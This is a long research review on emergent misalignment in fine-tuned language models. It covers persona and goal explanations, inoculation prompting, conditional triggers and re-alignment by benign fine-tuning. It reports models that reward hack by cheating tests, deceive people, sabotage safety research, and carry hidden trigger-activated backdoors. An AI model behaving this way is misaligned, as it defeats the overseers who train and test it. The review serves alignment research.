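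*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a model fits the data more stably and with lower loss by becoming broadly misaligned than by learning only the narrow behavior. If so, ordinary training will tend toward broad misalignment, and developers can avoid it only by taking specific steps to prevent it.

None of this weakens the best evidence for the goal view, which comes from the reward-model bias experiment. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the held-out biases had risen about as much as the trained ones, although measurements taken only at the end of a stage could miss a short delay. To argue against this evidence, a skeptic would have to show that the model could master the trained biases without picking up the others.

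### Why some questions bring out misalignment

Fine-tuned models misbehave much more on some questions than on others. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions. The model trained on insecure code scored 32 points lower than the one trained on secure code when asked for its wish, but only 2 points lower when replying to a user who had had enough of her husband. Zhang and colleagues found that the format of an answer also matters. After they trained a Qwen coding model on insecure code, its answers to a user who felt bored averaged 83 out of 100 for harmlessness, but almost 100 when it had to reply in JSON, a structured data format.

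Zhang and colleagues could partly predict this pattern from the model before the narrow fine-tuning. They used simple summaries of its internal activity as it read each question to predict how harmless its answers would be after the fine-tuning. The predictions accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation among questions. Predictions based on activity from the pretrained model, which had no assistant training, worked about as well. Different fine-tuning datasets also produced different patterns in the same model.

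*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a simpler predictor, the distance between the original model's representation of a question and the average of the training data. The smaller the distance, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper argues that emergent misalignment is predictable generalization from the data and fundamentally different from a change of persona. Costa and Vicente note that the relationship between distance and behavior was different when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

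This is a serious problem for a simple version of the character view, in which the assistant has become a villain whatever the topic. It is also a problem for explaining the misconduct by one general goal, because a model with such a goal should misbehave where that would help it, even on subjects far from its training. But the persona selection model already allows the conversation to affect which character appears, so a question that resembles the training data could bring out the bad character. Distance from the training data would then predict misconduct just as well as if the model had learned a habit that fades with distance.

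To decide between these, researchers could compare questions at the same distance from the training data and see whether the answers still fit a character. They could also test whether distance predicts misconduct equally well after they suppress the persona features. The *Not Magical* paper reports that no general misalignment direction transfers between fine-tuned models, but the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir swapped between models kept most of their effect. The two studies used different models and methods, and it isn't clear which result is more general.

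Another result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain by character. They trained models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both datasets made the models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a stronger effect. Popular chemistry answers hardly suggest a malicious author. They may instead have weakened the effects of the model's earlier safety training, as further training on almost anything can.

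If fine-tuning only wore away safety training, the misaligned model should behave much like the pretrained one. But their scores on individual questions were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 on average. On the question about the husband, the pretrained coding model averaged 68 for harmlessness, while the version trained on insecure code averaged 94. Forgetting probably contributes to the misalignment, but it doesn't explain which questions are affected.

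### Whether the model becomes worse at playing characters

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They tested this by asking models to answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 different people, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants. In each role, the models rated each of 30 statements ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

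Their first measure, susceptibility, captures how much the personas differ from one another. For each statement, they take the average rating given by each persona and compute the standard deviation of those averages, then average the result over all the statements. Their second measure, robustness, captures how steadily a persona gives the same answer:

robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of one persona's repeated ratings of the same statement)

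If a persona rates a statement 4 every time, those ratings add nothing to the denominator, whereas ratings that alternate between 1 and 5 lower robustness.

In the four model families Costa and Vicente compared, training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average and lowered robustness by 75%. After this training, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. They take this to mean the personas had become cruder, with fewer moderate opinions.

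The rise in susceptibility is a problem for their theory. Taken literally, it means that the personas' average answers moved further apart, but a model that can no longer tell characters apart should give similar answers for all of them. The researchers can explain the rise by the shift to extreme ratings, since a persona that used to answer 2 may now answer 0 while another goes from 3 to 5. They also acknowledge that susceptibility falls when nearly all the answers are the same. Collapse could therefore raise or lower susceptibility, which makes it a weak test of the theory.

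Robustness is easier to interpret, but training on secure code also lowered it, by 60% on average, so most of the instability came with fine-tuning in general. When a persona's repeated ratings varied after training on secure code, however, they usually covered only two neighboring ratings. Differences of two points or more were more common after training on insecure code.

Other controls make a general loss of ability unlikely. None of the four families had a statistically detectable drop in accuracy on a broad knowledge test. GPT-4o also answered perfectly when it had to look up a number in a table and return it in the questionnaire's format. Its results on a personality questionnaire were similar to those on the moral one. But after training on harmful medical, financial and sports data, susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models, and several of these increases were within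 the margin of error. The researchers used gentler training settings for those datasets, which may explain some of the difference.

To test whether the models trained on insecure code had simply adopted a toxic character, Costa and Vicente had the original models play eight such characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a ruthless hedge-fund executive. In these roles, the original models rated care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both highly, so Costa and Vicente argue that they had not simply adopted a toxic character. But all eight characters were openly cruel, and a deceptive one might well claim to value care and fairness.

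They also measured how many independent directions Qwen3-235B's internal activity varied along as it processed descriptions of 1,000 personas. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point. The comparison also used only one training run of each kind.

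To replace the character view, collapse would also have to explain why the models' answers are malicious. A model that mixes up its characters should give confused or inconsistent answers, and there is no obvious reason for it to recommend robbing a bank. Steering with persona features did produce malicious answers. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift in character and a collapse could happen together. They suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers in each role. If the model still became misaligned, collapse would not be necessary for misalignment.

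Unstable answers would be stronger evidence against the goal view if they appeared in a model's ordinary work, because a model whose aims changed each time would not have an objective as Marks and colleagues define it. But the questionnaires asked models to play assigned roles, so the answers are weak evidence of how steadily the assistant itself would pursue a high reward.

### What a single score hides

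Researchers usually report emergent misalignment as one number, the share of answers that another model judges misaligned. To test how much this leaves out, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately: toxic content, hostility to humanity, dangerous content, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on 3,202 test items, excluding items on the subject of its training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

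They express each change as a share of the room left for a behavior to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 30% counts as 0.22, for instance, but a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Deception was the behavior that shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets, but the original models already scored between 46% and 70% on it, so the formula makes increases in deception look larger than they would in percentage points.

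The usual score, based on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions, tracked the total amount of change well (its correlation with the average over the eight behaviors was 0.84) but was much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. In 68% of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 but produced a score of zero, so a study that used only the eight questions would have found no effect.

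A single score can make misalignment look more unified than it is. If one model has become deceptive and another sycophantic, both might score 10%, and a reader could think they had the same problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar separation between alignment and truthfulness when they trained models on code. Of 15 runs that became less aligned or less truthful, only 5 became both.

The results still show considerable unity. The single score accounted for about 60% of the variation in the eight-behavior profiles, and profiles were more alike among the most misaligned models. The researchers caution that this similarity may arise because badly misaligned models have less room to differ.

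Different profiles count against the idea that all these datasets give models the same goal or the same villainous character, but they are compatible with the more flexible view that Wang and colleagues' results suggest, in which each dataset brings out its own mixture of characters. To test that view, researchers would need to predict a model's profile before training it, based on the kind of person the data suggest. Domingues and colleagues did not attempt this, although their benchmark would make it possible.

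Their own measurements are also limited, because they used one training run for each combination of model and dataset and relied on two language models as judges. The worst-affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary mistakes. They cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who found that scoring the same answers with a different judge or cutoff substantially changed the misalignment rate. Differences of a few percentage points between studies are therefore weak evidence about which training data or models are safer.

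## Whether the reason implied by the training data decides how far behavior spreads

Experiments that train different behaviors can't easily separate the three explanations, because a new behavior may suggest a different goal and a different character, and may also be easier or harder to learn. Domingues and colleagues add that the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training methods. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026) changed the reward for health conversations, but this also changes what the model learns to say. A clearer test keeps the trained replies the same and changes only the prompts, so that the data imply a different reason for them. If the replies alone decide how far a behavior spreads, new prompts should make no difference.

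The character view predicts that the reason implied by the training data will make a large difference to how far behavior spreads. In the invented calculation about honest programmers and saboteurs, each flawed program multiplied the odds that the programmer was a saboteur by 90. If a teacher had asked for flawed code to show a class, each program would multiply those odds by a number close to 1, so even thousands of examples would barely change them.

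On the goal view, the request matters because the harmless goal of doing what the user asks is enough to explain the flawed code, so the model doesn't need to acquire an aim of causing harm. Skeptics can also accept that new prompts matter, but on their account the model may simply tie its bad behavior to the added text, and then behave well on any test that leaves the text out.

### The same insecure code, written for a class

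Betley and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They kept the insecure code replies that had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but rewrote the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They varied the purpose and wording of these requests. GPT-4o trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

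In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that the models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained with the original messages. So the new messages had not simply kept the training from working, as blocking persona directions might have done in Nadaf's experiment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested the control with questions made to resemble its training data. They surrounded each question with text about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate. The GPT-4.1 control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this added text and almost never without it. The text contained no request for harm and included a statement that the answer would have no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers, with or without the added text.

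The harmless purpose had therefore hidden some of GPT-4.1's misalignment. But GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, had a misalignment rate of only 0.3% under the same wrapper and 0.4% under a template for web code. If GPT-4o's misalignment had merely depended on mentions of classes, the wrapper should have triggered it. The control is still good evidence that the implied reason matters for GPT-4o, though some other prompt might resemble the training data more closely.

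### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea deliberately. In the training prompts, a developer tells the model to produce the unwanted behavior, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues published the method at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

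Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples. When tested without that instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but showed almost no broad misalignment. The same instruction also reduced broad misalignment from training on examples of reward hacking, and on a dataset in which the assistant professes odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the instruction, training on those tastes had caused some broad misalignment, and the researchers suggest this is because the model perceives bad intent in them.

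The content of the instruction mattered. A meaningless string gave no protection, and neither did a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but left out the statement that the code often had subtle errors. Wichers and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the small model Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as to use only lowercase letters, did much worse.

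Wichers and colleagues also found that an instruction usually protected better if it brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training. In the four cases where they could measure this, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. For a question and a reply, it defines

A = log P(reply | question with instruction) − log P(reply | question alone),

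where both probabilities come from the model before fine-tuning. The higher A is, the more of the reply the instruction already explains. Suppose training pushes the probability of a flawed program to 0.9, and the model starts at 0.001 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. Training has to raise the log-probability by log(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8, in the first case, but only by log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.6, in the second. The difference, 6.2, is A. A smaller gap leaves less pressure to change the model in general, which is roughly how Tan and colleagues explain the method.

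The formula does not depend on whether the reason is a good one. Both an innocent reason for flawed code (teaching a class) and a wicked one (being an evil assistant) reduced the spread. This goes against a natural reading of the class experiment, in which the model stays good because its training portrayed it as helpful. The character view can explain the result if the wickedness belongs to the role in the instruction, so that the replies reveal little about the assistant's usual character. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project gives an explanation of this kind. The original theory was that the instruction made reward hacking a form of obedience. This person now thinks that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't have to strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

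Later work replaced the stated reason with an adapter, which contains no statement about what the user wants or what the developers allow. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained a small adapter to produce only the unwanted behavior. They kept it attached and frozen while they trained a second adapter on the actual task, then removed the first. Averaged over nine setups, this suppressed unwanted behavior more strongly than inoculation prompts did, but it also kept less of the wanted behavior, and the margins of error were wide. Both methods seem to work because something other than the weights being trained already accounts for the behavior, and a reason in the prompt is one way to provide this.

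This also explains several failures of the method. An instruction can't account for behavior it doesn't bring out. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompts did not stop models from learning hate speech, which the original model refused to write, or a cipher the original model did not know. Adapters worked in both cases.

Other failures are harder to explain. When Wichers and colleagues tried to keep a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to math problems, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a similar task redesigned to prevent shortcuts, inoculated models rarely corrected the user. Reducing a model's tendency to agree does not by itself teach it to find and state the right answer.

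### Permission to exploit coding tasks

These experiments used fixed demonstrations, but in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned from its own attempts. They gave the model documents describing ways to reward hack, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The evaluations for this misbehavior included ordinary chat questions, scenarios in which the model used tools, and realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

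The timing suggests the two changes were connected, but many things change together in a training run. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When the training prompt described the hacks as acceptable, the model still learned them, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using this method to train its Claude models.

This result counts against the claim that the wider misbehavior came from an aim of scoring well. The reward favored hacking whether or not the prompt allowed it, so a model that had learned this aim should have misbehaved about as widely in both cases. A defender of the goal view could reply that permission lets the model learn a narrower goal, such as scoring well by any method the prompt allows. The character view explains the result without this adjustment, since only forbidden cheating suggests a dishonest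 character. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn from their original training text to associate reward hacking with misalignment, and that permission interrupts this association. They recommend telling models during training that developers expect them to exploit flawed rewards and that doing so is compatible with good behavior. Adapters succeed without giving the model any explanation, which makes it less likely that the model must understand that hacking is acceptable.

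MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding the permission afterward, by rewriting the prompts of finished episodes to say that hacking was acceptable and fine-tuning a model on the result. The model still became misaligned, especially on tasks with tools. If it had only tied its misbehavior to the added text, the rewritten prompts should have protected it about as well as the original method did, because the text was again present in training and missing from the tests. One possible explanation is that the episodes still contained private reasoning written when the model had no permission to hack. If the model had described hacking as cheating there, rewriting the prompt would not have removed that description.

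Training on demonstrations also seems to require a more specific reason than reinforcement learning does. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues, notes that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while their own fine-tuning experiments needed instructions that named the specific misbehavior. This would make sense if an instruction has to explain the replies the model is trained on. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its replies after reading the instruction, so the instruction has already helped produce any hack the model finds.

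### Whether the added text is only a cue

Anthropic's tests left out the training instruction, so we can't tell from the 75–90% reduction whether the misalignment would return if the instruction were present. Models can tie misbehavior to a cue without anyone giving a reason. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

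*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) makes the most detailed case that inoculation works partly in this way. In seven setups based on the earlier experiments, Riché and Warncke replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant text, such as a fact about Venus or an introduction to a perfume designer. If the implied reason is what matters, irrelevant text should have no effect. But in the insecure-code setup, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced the broad misalignment. Training under one neutral prompt and testing under another also reduced it.

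Riché and Warncke also reworded the inoculation prompt in many ways, so that the training data gave the same reason but had no fixed text to serve as a cue. This eliminated the protection in the insecure-code setup and removed most of it in one based on reward hacking, which is strong evidence that the prompt worked as a cue in those setups. Other results were less consistent. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the trained habits spread more, and in another setup the reworded prompts still suppressed the unwanted habit. Riché and Warncke conclude that the cue explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but they can't tell how much. They used small models and one training run per condition. The class experiment is also evidence against the cue explanation, because its requests varied in wording and still protected GPT-4o.

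A cue should bring the behavior back even when the text around it has a different meaning. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the harmless biographical answers that lead a model to take on a Hitler persona. They trained GPT-4.1 on these answers with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, most of these models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt any unexpected characters, also raised it substantially, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

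The vagueness of that prompt may be part of the problem. When the researchers instead asked for the sort of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, which describes the training data much more accurately, the persona disappeared in every run and came back only under very similar prompts. This would be expected if the model relies less on a prompt as a cue when the prompt gives a better reason for the training data, although the researchers warn against drawing a general rule from two prompts.

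Single words can also matter more than the meaning of the sentence they appear in. Tan and colleagues studied a model that was instructed to love owls and wrote lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to favor owls too. Instructions to love owls blocked this effect, but so did an instruction to hate them, while an instruction to love birds did not. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark misbehavior, and prompts that negated the instruction often still triggered the misbehavior. English synonyms for the word often did too, so the models had learned something about its meaning, but both effects varied widely between training runs.

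*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain these odd triggers. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, a prompt was more likely to bring back a suppressed behavior if it put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity between internal states predicted the behavior better than similarity in wording or meaning did. If this explains the triggers, the cue is the model's internal representation of the prompt, rather than the text itself or the reason it gives. The finding is a correlation and covers only two behaviors.

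### An experiment that would separate reason from cue

To separate the two readings, an experiment needs training prompts that share their words and subject but imply different reasons for the same replies. Suppose every user in the training data says they teach a programming class. In one version they ask for code with security flaws for students to find, and in the other they ask for secure code for students to copy. The assistant gives the same flawed programs in both, so it does what the teacher asked in the first version but betrays the teacher in the second. The researchers would train a model on each version, then ask both models unrelated questions, with and without a mention of teaching a class.

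| Users asked for | Test question | Misalignment if the reason decides | Misalignment if the cue decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| flawed code | mentions a class | low | high |
| flawed code | no class | low | low |
| secure code | mentions a class | high | high |
| secure code | no class | high | low |

A mixture of the two would give intermediate rates, and the differences between rows would show how much each contributed. The researchers would have to vary the wording, use several training runs, and check that both versions taught the model to write flawed code equally well. They could add a third version, in which users want the flaws so they can harm whoever runs the code. This version should also cause little misalignment if a request protects a model just by making the replies less surprising, but a lot if the reason has to be innocent.

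None of the 2026 studies above combines these conditions, but several have tried parts of the design. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* comes closest. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad behavior protected better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, whereas all of the misalignment should have come back if the prompt were only a cue. But the Hitler persona became more common than in models without inoculation when its inoculation prompt was present again, so the balance between reason and cue differs from case to case.

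An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues changed what a prompt meant to the model while keeping its words the same. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in German when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model answered in German as Bob too, even though the second stage used the same prompt. German also spread to Bob when they kept the first stage but used an ordinary prompt for the second, so having learned to answer in Spanish as Bob was not enough to prevent the spread. The Alice prompt prevented it only when the model already had a reason to answer in German as Alice, which the prompt's wording alone can't explain. In a version with capital letters, however, the name Alice limited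 the spread much less.

Dubiński and colleagues varied how fully the training data stated the reason for a behavior. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, under a prompt that presented them as a kind of game. With the same prompt at test time, 18.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers came with another model's private reasoning, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. It was 6.3% when they trained on the same answers with the reasoning deleted and only its empty markers left, so most of the improvement came from something other than the stated reason, perhaps the format.

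The same researchers found that it also helps if the model writes its own training answers under the inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning. This may be part of why the method worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model also produced its own answers and reasoning. Checking this would require repeating that training and testing the model with the permission back in its prompt.

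## Whether a small benign fine-tune removes broad misalignment

Inoculation has to start before a model learns the bad behavior, but developers may notice broad misalignment only after training. Wang and colleagues found that a short fine-tune on a small benign dataset can then make the model behave well again, at least by the usual test, even on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. They call this emergent re-alignment.

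### How much data it took

Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that they had made broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned it further on secure code in one run and on correct health advice, unrelated to the original training, in another. During both runs, they tested the model on the same 44 questions they had used to detect the misalignment. The share of misaligned answers started above 12% and fell steeply, with several measurements at about 1% before the end. After 35 training steps of four examples each, it was 0.1% with secure code, where only a single ambiguous answer remained, and 0.5% with health advice.

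The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four examples each come to 140. Even 200 is only a thirtieth of the 6,000 examples in the original fine-tune, but this comparison probably makes repair look easier than it was. The 6,000 is the size of the insecure-code dataset, and fewer examples might have been enough to misalign the model. The researchers also normally trained on 64 examples per step. At that rate the original fine-tune took about 94 steps, so the repair updated the weights more than a third as many times.

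Another of the researchers' measurements suggests why training on correct health advice can repair a model that became misaligned through training on code. When they artificially strengthened the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, the model got better at predicting the answers in all their datasets of bad advice and worse at predicting those in almost all their datasets of good advice. Weakening the feature should therefore make correct answers more probable on any subject, so training on correct answers should weaken the feature. This evidence is indirect, because they made the measurement in the original model and not during a repair.

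Re-alignment works better in some models than in others. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) misaligned and then re-aligned GPT-4.1 models of three sizes, using either trivia or code. With trivia, the full-size model's harmfulness score returned almost to its original level, but the mini and nano versions did not fully recover. The nano version trained on code scored 0.21 before re-alignment and 0.23 after, a difference that means little given how widely its scores varied. So although a few hundred good examples were enough for GPT-4o, a developer can't assume they will be enough for a small model.

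### What the repair left behind

The 44 questions cover only part of what can go wrong. Domingues and colleagues showed that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues also ran a wider test, with 179 prompts, that measured several kinds of misconduct separately. Every kind declined as the model trained on secure code, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps (720 examples). Wang and colleagues defined normal as the scores of a model trained only on secure code, because any fine-tuning, even on good data, made some problems, such as hallucination, more common.

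Wang and colleagues also checked whether the re-aligned models still wrote insecure code, the narrow behavior that had led to the broad misalignment. After re-alignment, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. The toxic persona feature weakened after training on health advice too, but it remained above its original level. They suggest that data from the same domain may reverse the original fine-tune, while data from another domain mainly stops its effects from spreading.

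These results could mean that the misalignment depended on a single variable, roughly how strongly the model favors a bad character, and that a few good examples reset it. They could also mean that the good examples only suppressed the misalignment, so the model behaves well in most situations but can still behave badly in some. The misalignment that remained after the fine-tune is consistent with both explanations, because an incomplete reset would also leave some.

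The earlier calculation with invented numbers shows how. After three flawed programs, a saboteur was 73 times as likely as an honest programmer. Honest programmers wrote correct programs 99% of the time and saboteurs 10% of the time, so each correct program multiplies the odds of an honest programmer by 9.9. After four correct programs, an honest programmer is about 132 times as likely as a saboteur, and sabotage would rarely show up in a test. But two more flawed programs would make a saboteur the likelier author, whereas it originally took three. It takes six correct programs in total to bring the odds back to at least the original 10,000 to 1.

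Even if a single variable causes the misalignment, a model can look repaired well before it is. In that case, the remaining misalignment should be fairly general, and more good examples should eventually remove it. If the model has instead learned to misbehave only in certain situations, the misalignment should return mainly when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

Nadaf found some evidence against the simplest version of the single-variable reading. Removing his persona directions throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but removing them from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). Either the misalignment also depends on something outside those directions, or removing them at that stage is a weaker intervention. But steering with a single feature reduced misalignment to close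 to 1% in some of Vetter and colleagues' models, so the answer may differ between models.

### Prompts that resemble the bad training data

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment returns after benign fine-tuning when a prompt resembles the bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary requests for help, with replies written by GPT-4.1. They then asked the models the eight standard questions (about wishes, boredom, money and so on), both in plain form and with an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the questions look more like the insecure-code data but had nothing to do with harm.

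After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions and was about as accurate as the original model on TruthfulQA. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, as did DeepSeek-V3.1, even after about 43,000 benign examples. Other reminders of code, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also led to more misaligned answers than the plain questions did.

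This shows that the repair was incomplete, but 0.41% is a very low rate. It corresponds to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs), mostly in response to two of the questions. By comparison, a GPT-4o model trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% benign chat, with no such repair, gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same instruction. The benign training therefore removed nearly all of the misalignment, even on prompts that resembled the bad data. This result gives little support to the idea that the misalignment survived intact but hidden.

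Mixing good and bad data in one dataset had a more worrying result, because the benign data mostly hid the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the coding instruction was added. The two experiments did not use matched amounts of data, so the comparison is rough. The results probably differ because a model trained on a mixture keeps seeing insecure code until the end, so it has to learn to behave one way with code and another way in chat. When the benign data comes afterward, training no longer reinforces the bad behavior.

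Dubiński and colleagues used only chat data for the repair. Wang and colleagues' model was less likely to write insecure code after training on secure code than after training on health advice, so secure code might have removed more of the misalignment that remained under the coding instruction. A developer who knows what the bad data was could easily check this, but one who doesn't is unlikely to guess which prompts to try. Measuring persona features might help in that case, since the toxic persona feature was still raised after training on health advice.

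MacDiarmid and colleagues found that much more misalignment remained after more conventional safety training. Their model had become misaligned while learning to cheat on coding tasks, and they then used reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts to make it safe. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests but persisted on some tests in which the model worked as an agent, with 70% of it remaining in the worst case. Because this was ordinary safety training rather than a fine-tune on a few hundred examples, a shortage of data seems unlikely to explain what remained.

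One would expect this result if the safety training had only hidden the misalignment, because the agentic tests resemble the coding tasks on which the model had learned to cheat. But safety training on chats might carry over poorly to agentic work in any model, even one that had never learned to cheat. Agentic tasks unrelated to code, such as planning a trip, could help tell these explanations apart. The model should behave better on them than on coding tasks if resemblance to the bad training matters, and about equally badly on both if the safety training simply doesn't carry over to agentic work.

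A hidden behavior that researchers deliberately train into a model can be very persistent. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, trained models to behave maliciously only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Under some conditions, this behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers try to provoke the bad behavior and then train against it. Like models trained on a mixture, these models had learned both when to misbehave and when not to, so their behavior may be harder to remove than misalignment that a model shows everywhere.

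### Misaligning a repaired model again

If the benign data only hides the misalignment, misaligning the model a second time should take less bad data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran the training sequence needed to test this. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again.

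Training on a first round of risky answers quickly misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples were enough to realign it. The model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky answers, as if the safe training had made it resistant.

The immunity depended on a difference in length between the safe and risky answers. Rao and colleagues noticed that their safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer. After they shortened the safe answers to match, the second round made the model misaligned again. They don't explain why. The model might have linked short answers with risky advice and long ones with safe advice, in which case training on more short, risky answers would have changed its long answers little.

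Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggests, and may partly reflect superficial features of the data. Nadaf objects that the difference in length was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated for their own experiment, not in the datasets of the studies they criticize. He adds that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment. He seems right, since the model still became broadly misaligned with the matched data. It is less clear whether re-alignment was still rapid. Rao and colleagues say in their summary that rapid re-alignment largely disappeared with matched lengths, but elsewhere they describe the matched data as producing repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment. They also don't report whether the second misalignment took fewer examples than the first.

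Nadaf tried to remove misalignment by editing a model's weights instead of training it further. To check whether the edit had removed the misalignment or only suppressed it, he added his persona directions back to the edited model's activity in increasing amounts. The edited model began to favor misaligned answers at the same amount as the unedited one. When he extracted the directions again, about 97% of what he found lay in the part of the model's activity that the edit was supposed to have cleared. A trigger prompt also brought back the preference for misaligned answers. He measured the probabilities of prepared answers, not answers the model wrote itself, and tried only one family of edits. He concludes that a low rate of misaligned answers on ordinary questions shouldn't count as proof that a model has been repaired.

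His other results make this check harder to interpret for re-aligned models. Adding the same directions to the original model, which had no bad training, also made it misaligned. Any capable model can probably write as a bad character, so a repair can't reasonably be expected to remove that ability. The fair comparison is between the re-aligned model and the original.

### Measuring whether a repair is complete

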